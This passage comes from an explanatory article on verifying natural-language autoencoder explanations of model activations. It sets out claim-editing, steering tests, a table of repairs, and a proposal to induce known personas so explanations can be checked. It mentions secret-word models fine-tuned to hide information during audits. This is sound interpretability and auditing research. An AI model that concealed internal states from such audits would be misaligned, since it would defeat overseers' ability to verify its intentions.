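Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a claim in a characterization by editing it, decoding both versions and comparing the vectors. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting identifications and characterizations separately, along with the NLA's error rate on claims that people can check. They would require more evidence for an audit than for exploratory work.

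| Repair | What it changes | What it checks claims against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched rivals in evaluation | The test | So far, the input text | Doesn't improve the explanations |
| Matched rivals in training | The NLA | Accounts labelled true or false | Untested, and needs reliable labels |
| Late accuracy reward | The NLA | The input text and likely continuations | Ignores claims about the model's inner state |
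| Decodability supervision | The model under study | A separate probe | Covers only chosen content |
| Editing and steering | How people use an explanation | The model's behaviour | Different characterizations can predict the same change |

None of these repairs gives researchers a correct answer against which to check a claim about a model's intentions. Denamganaï suggests creating the internal state deliberately, so that researchers know what a true account should contain. They could have a model read the same transcript twice, steering it towards a different persona each time. Anyone with only the transcript would have to guess which persona was active, so explanations that identified it better than chance would have to draw on the activation. Researchers would still need to confirm by other means that the model had adopted the intended persona, and that steering hadn't produced activations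 unlike those the NLA was trained on. Torrielli and colleagues apply the same idea in their secret-word models, using fine-tuning instead of steering.
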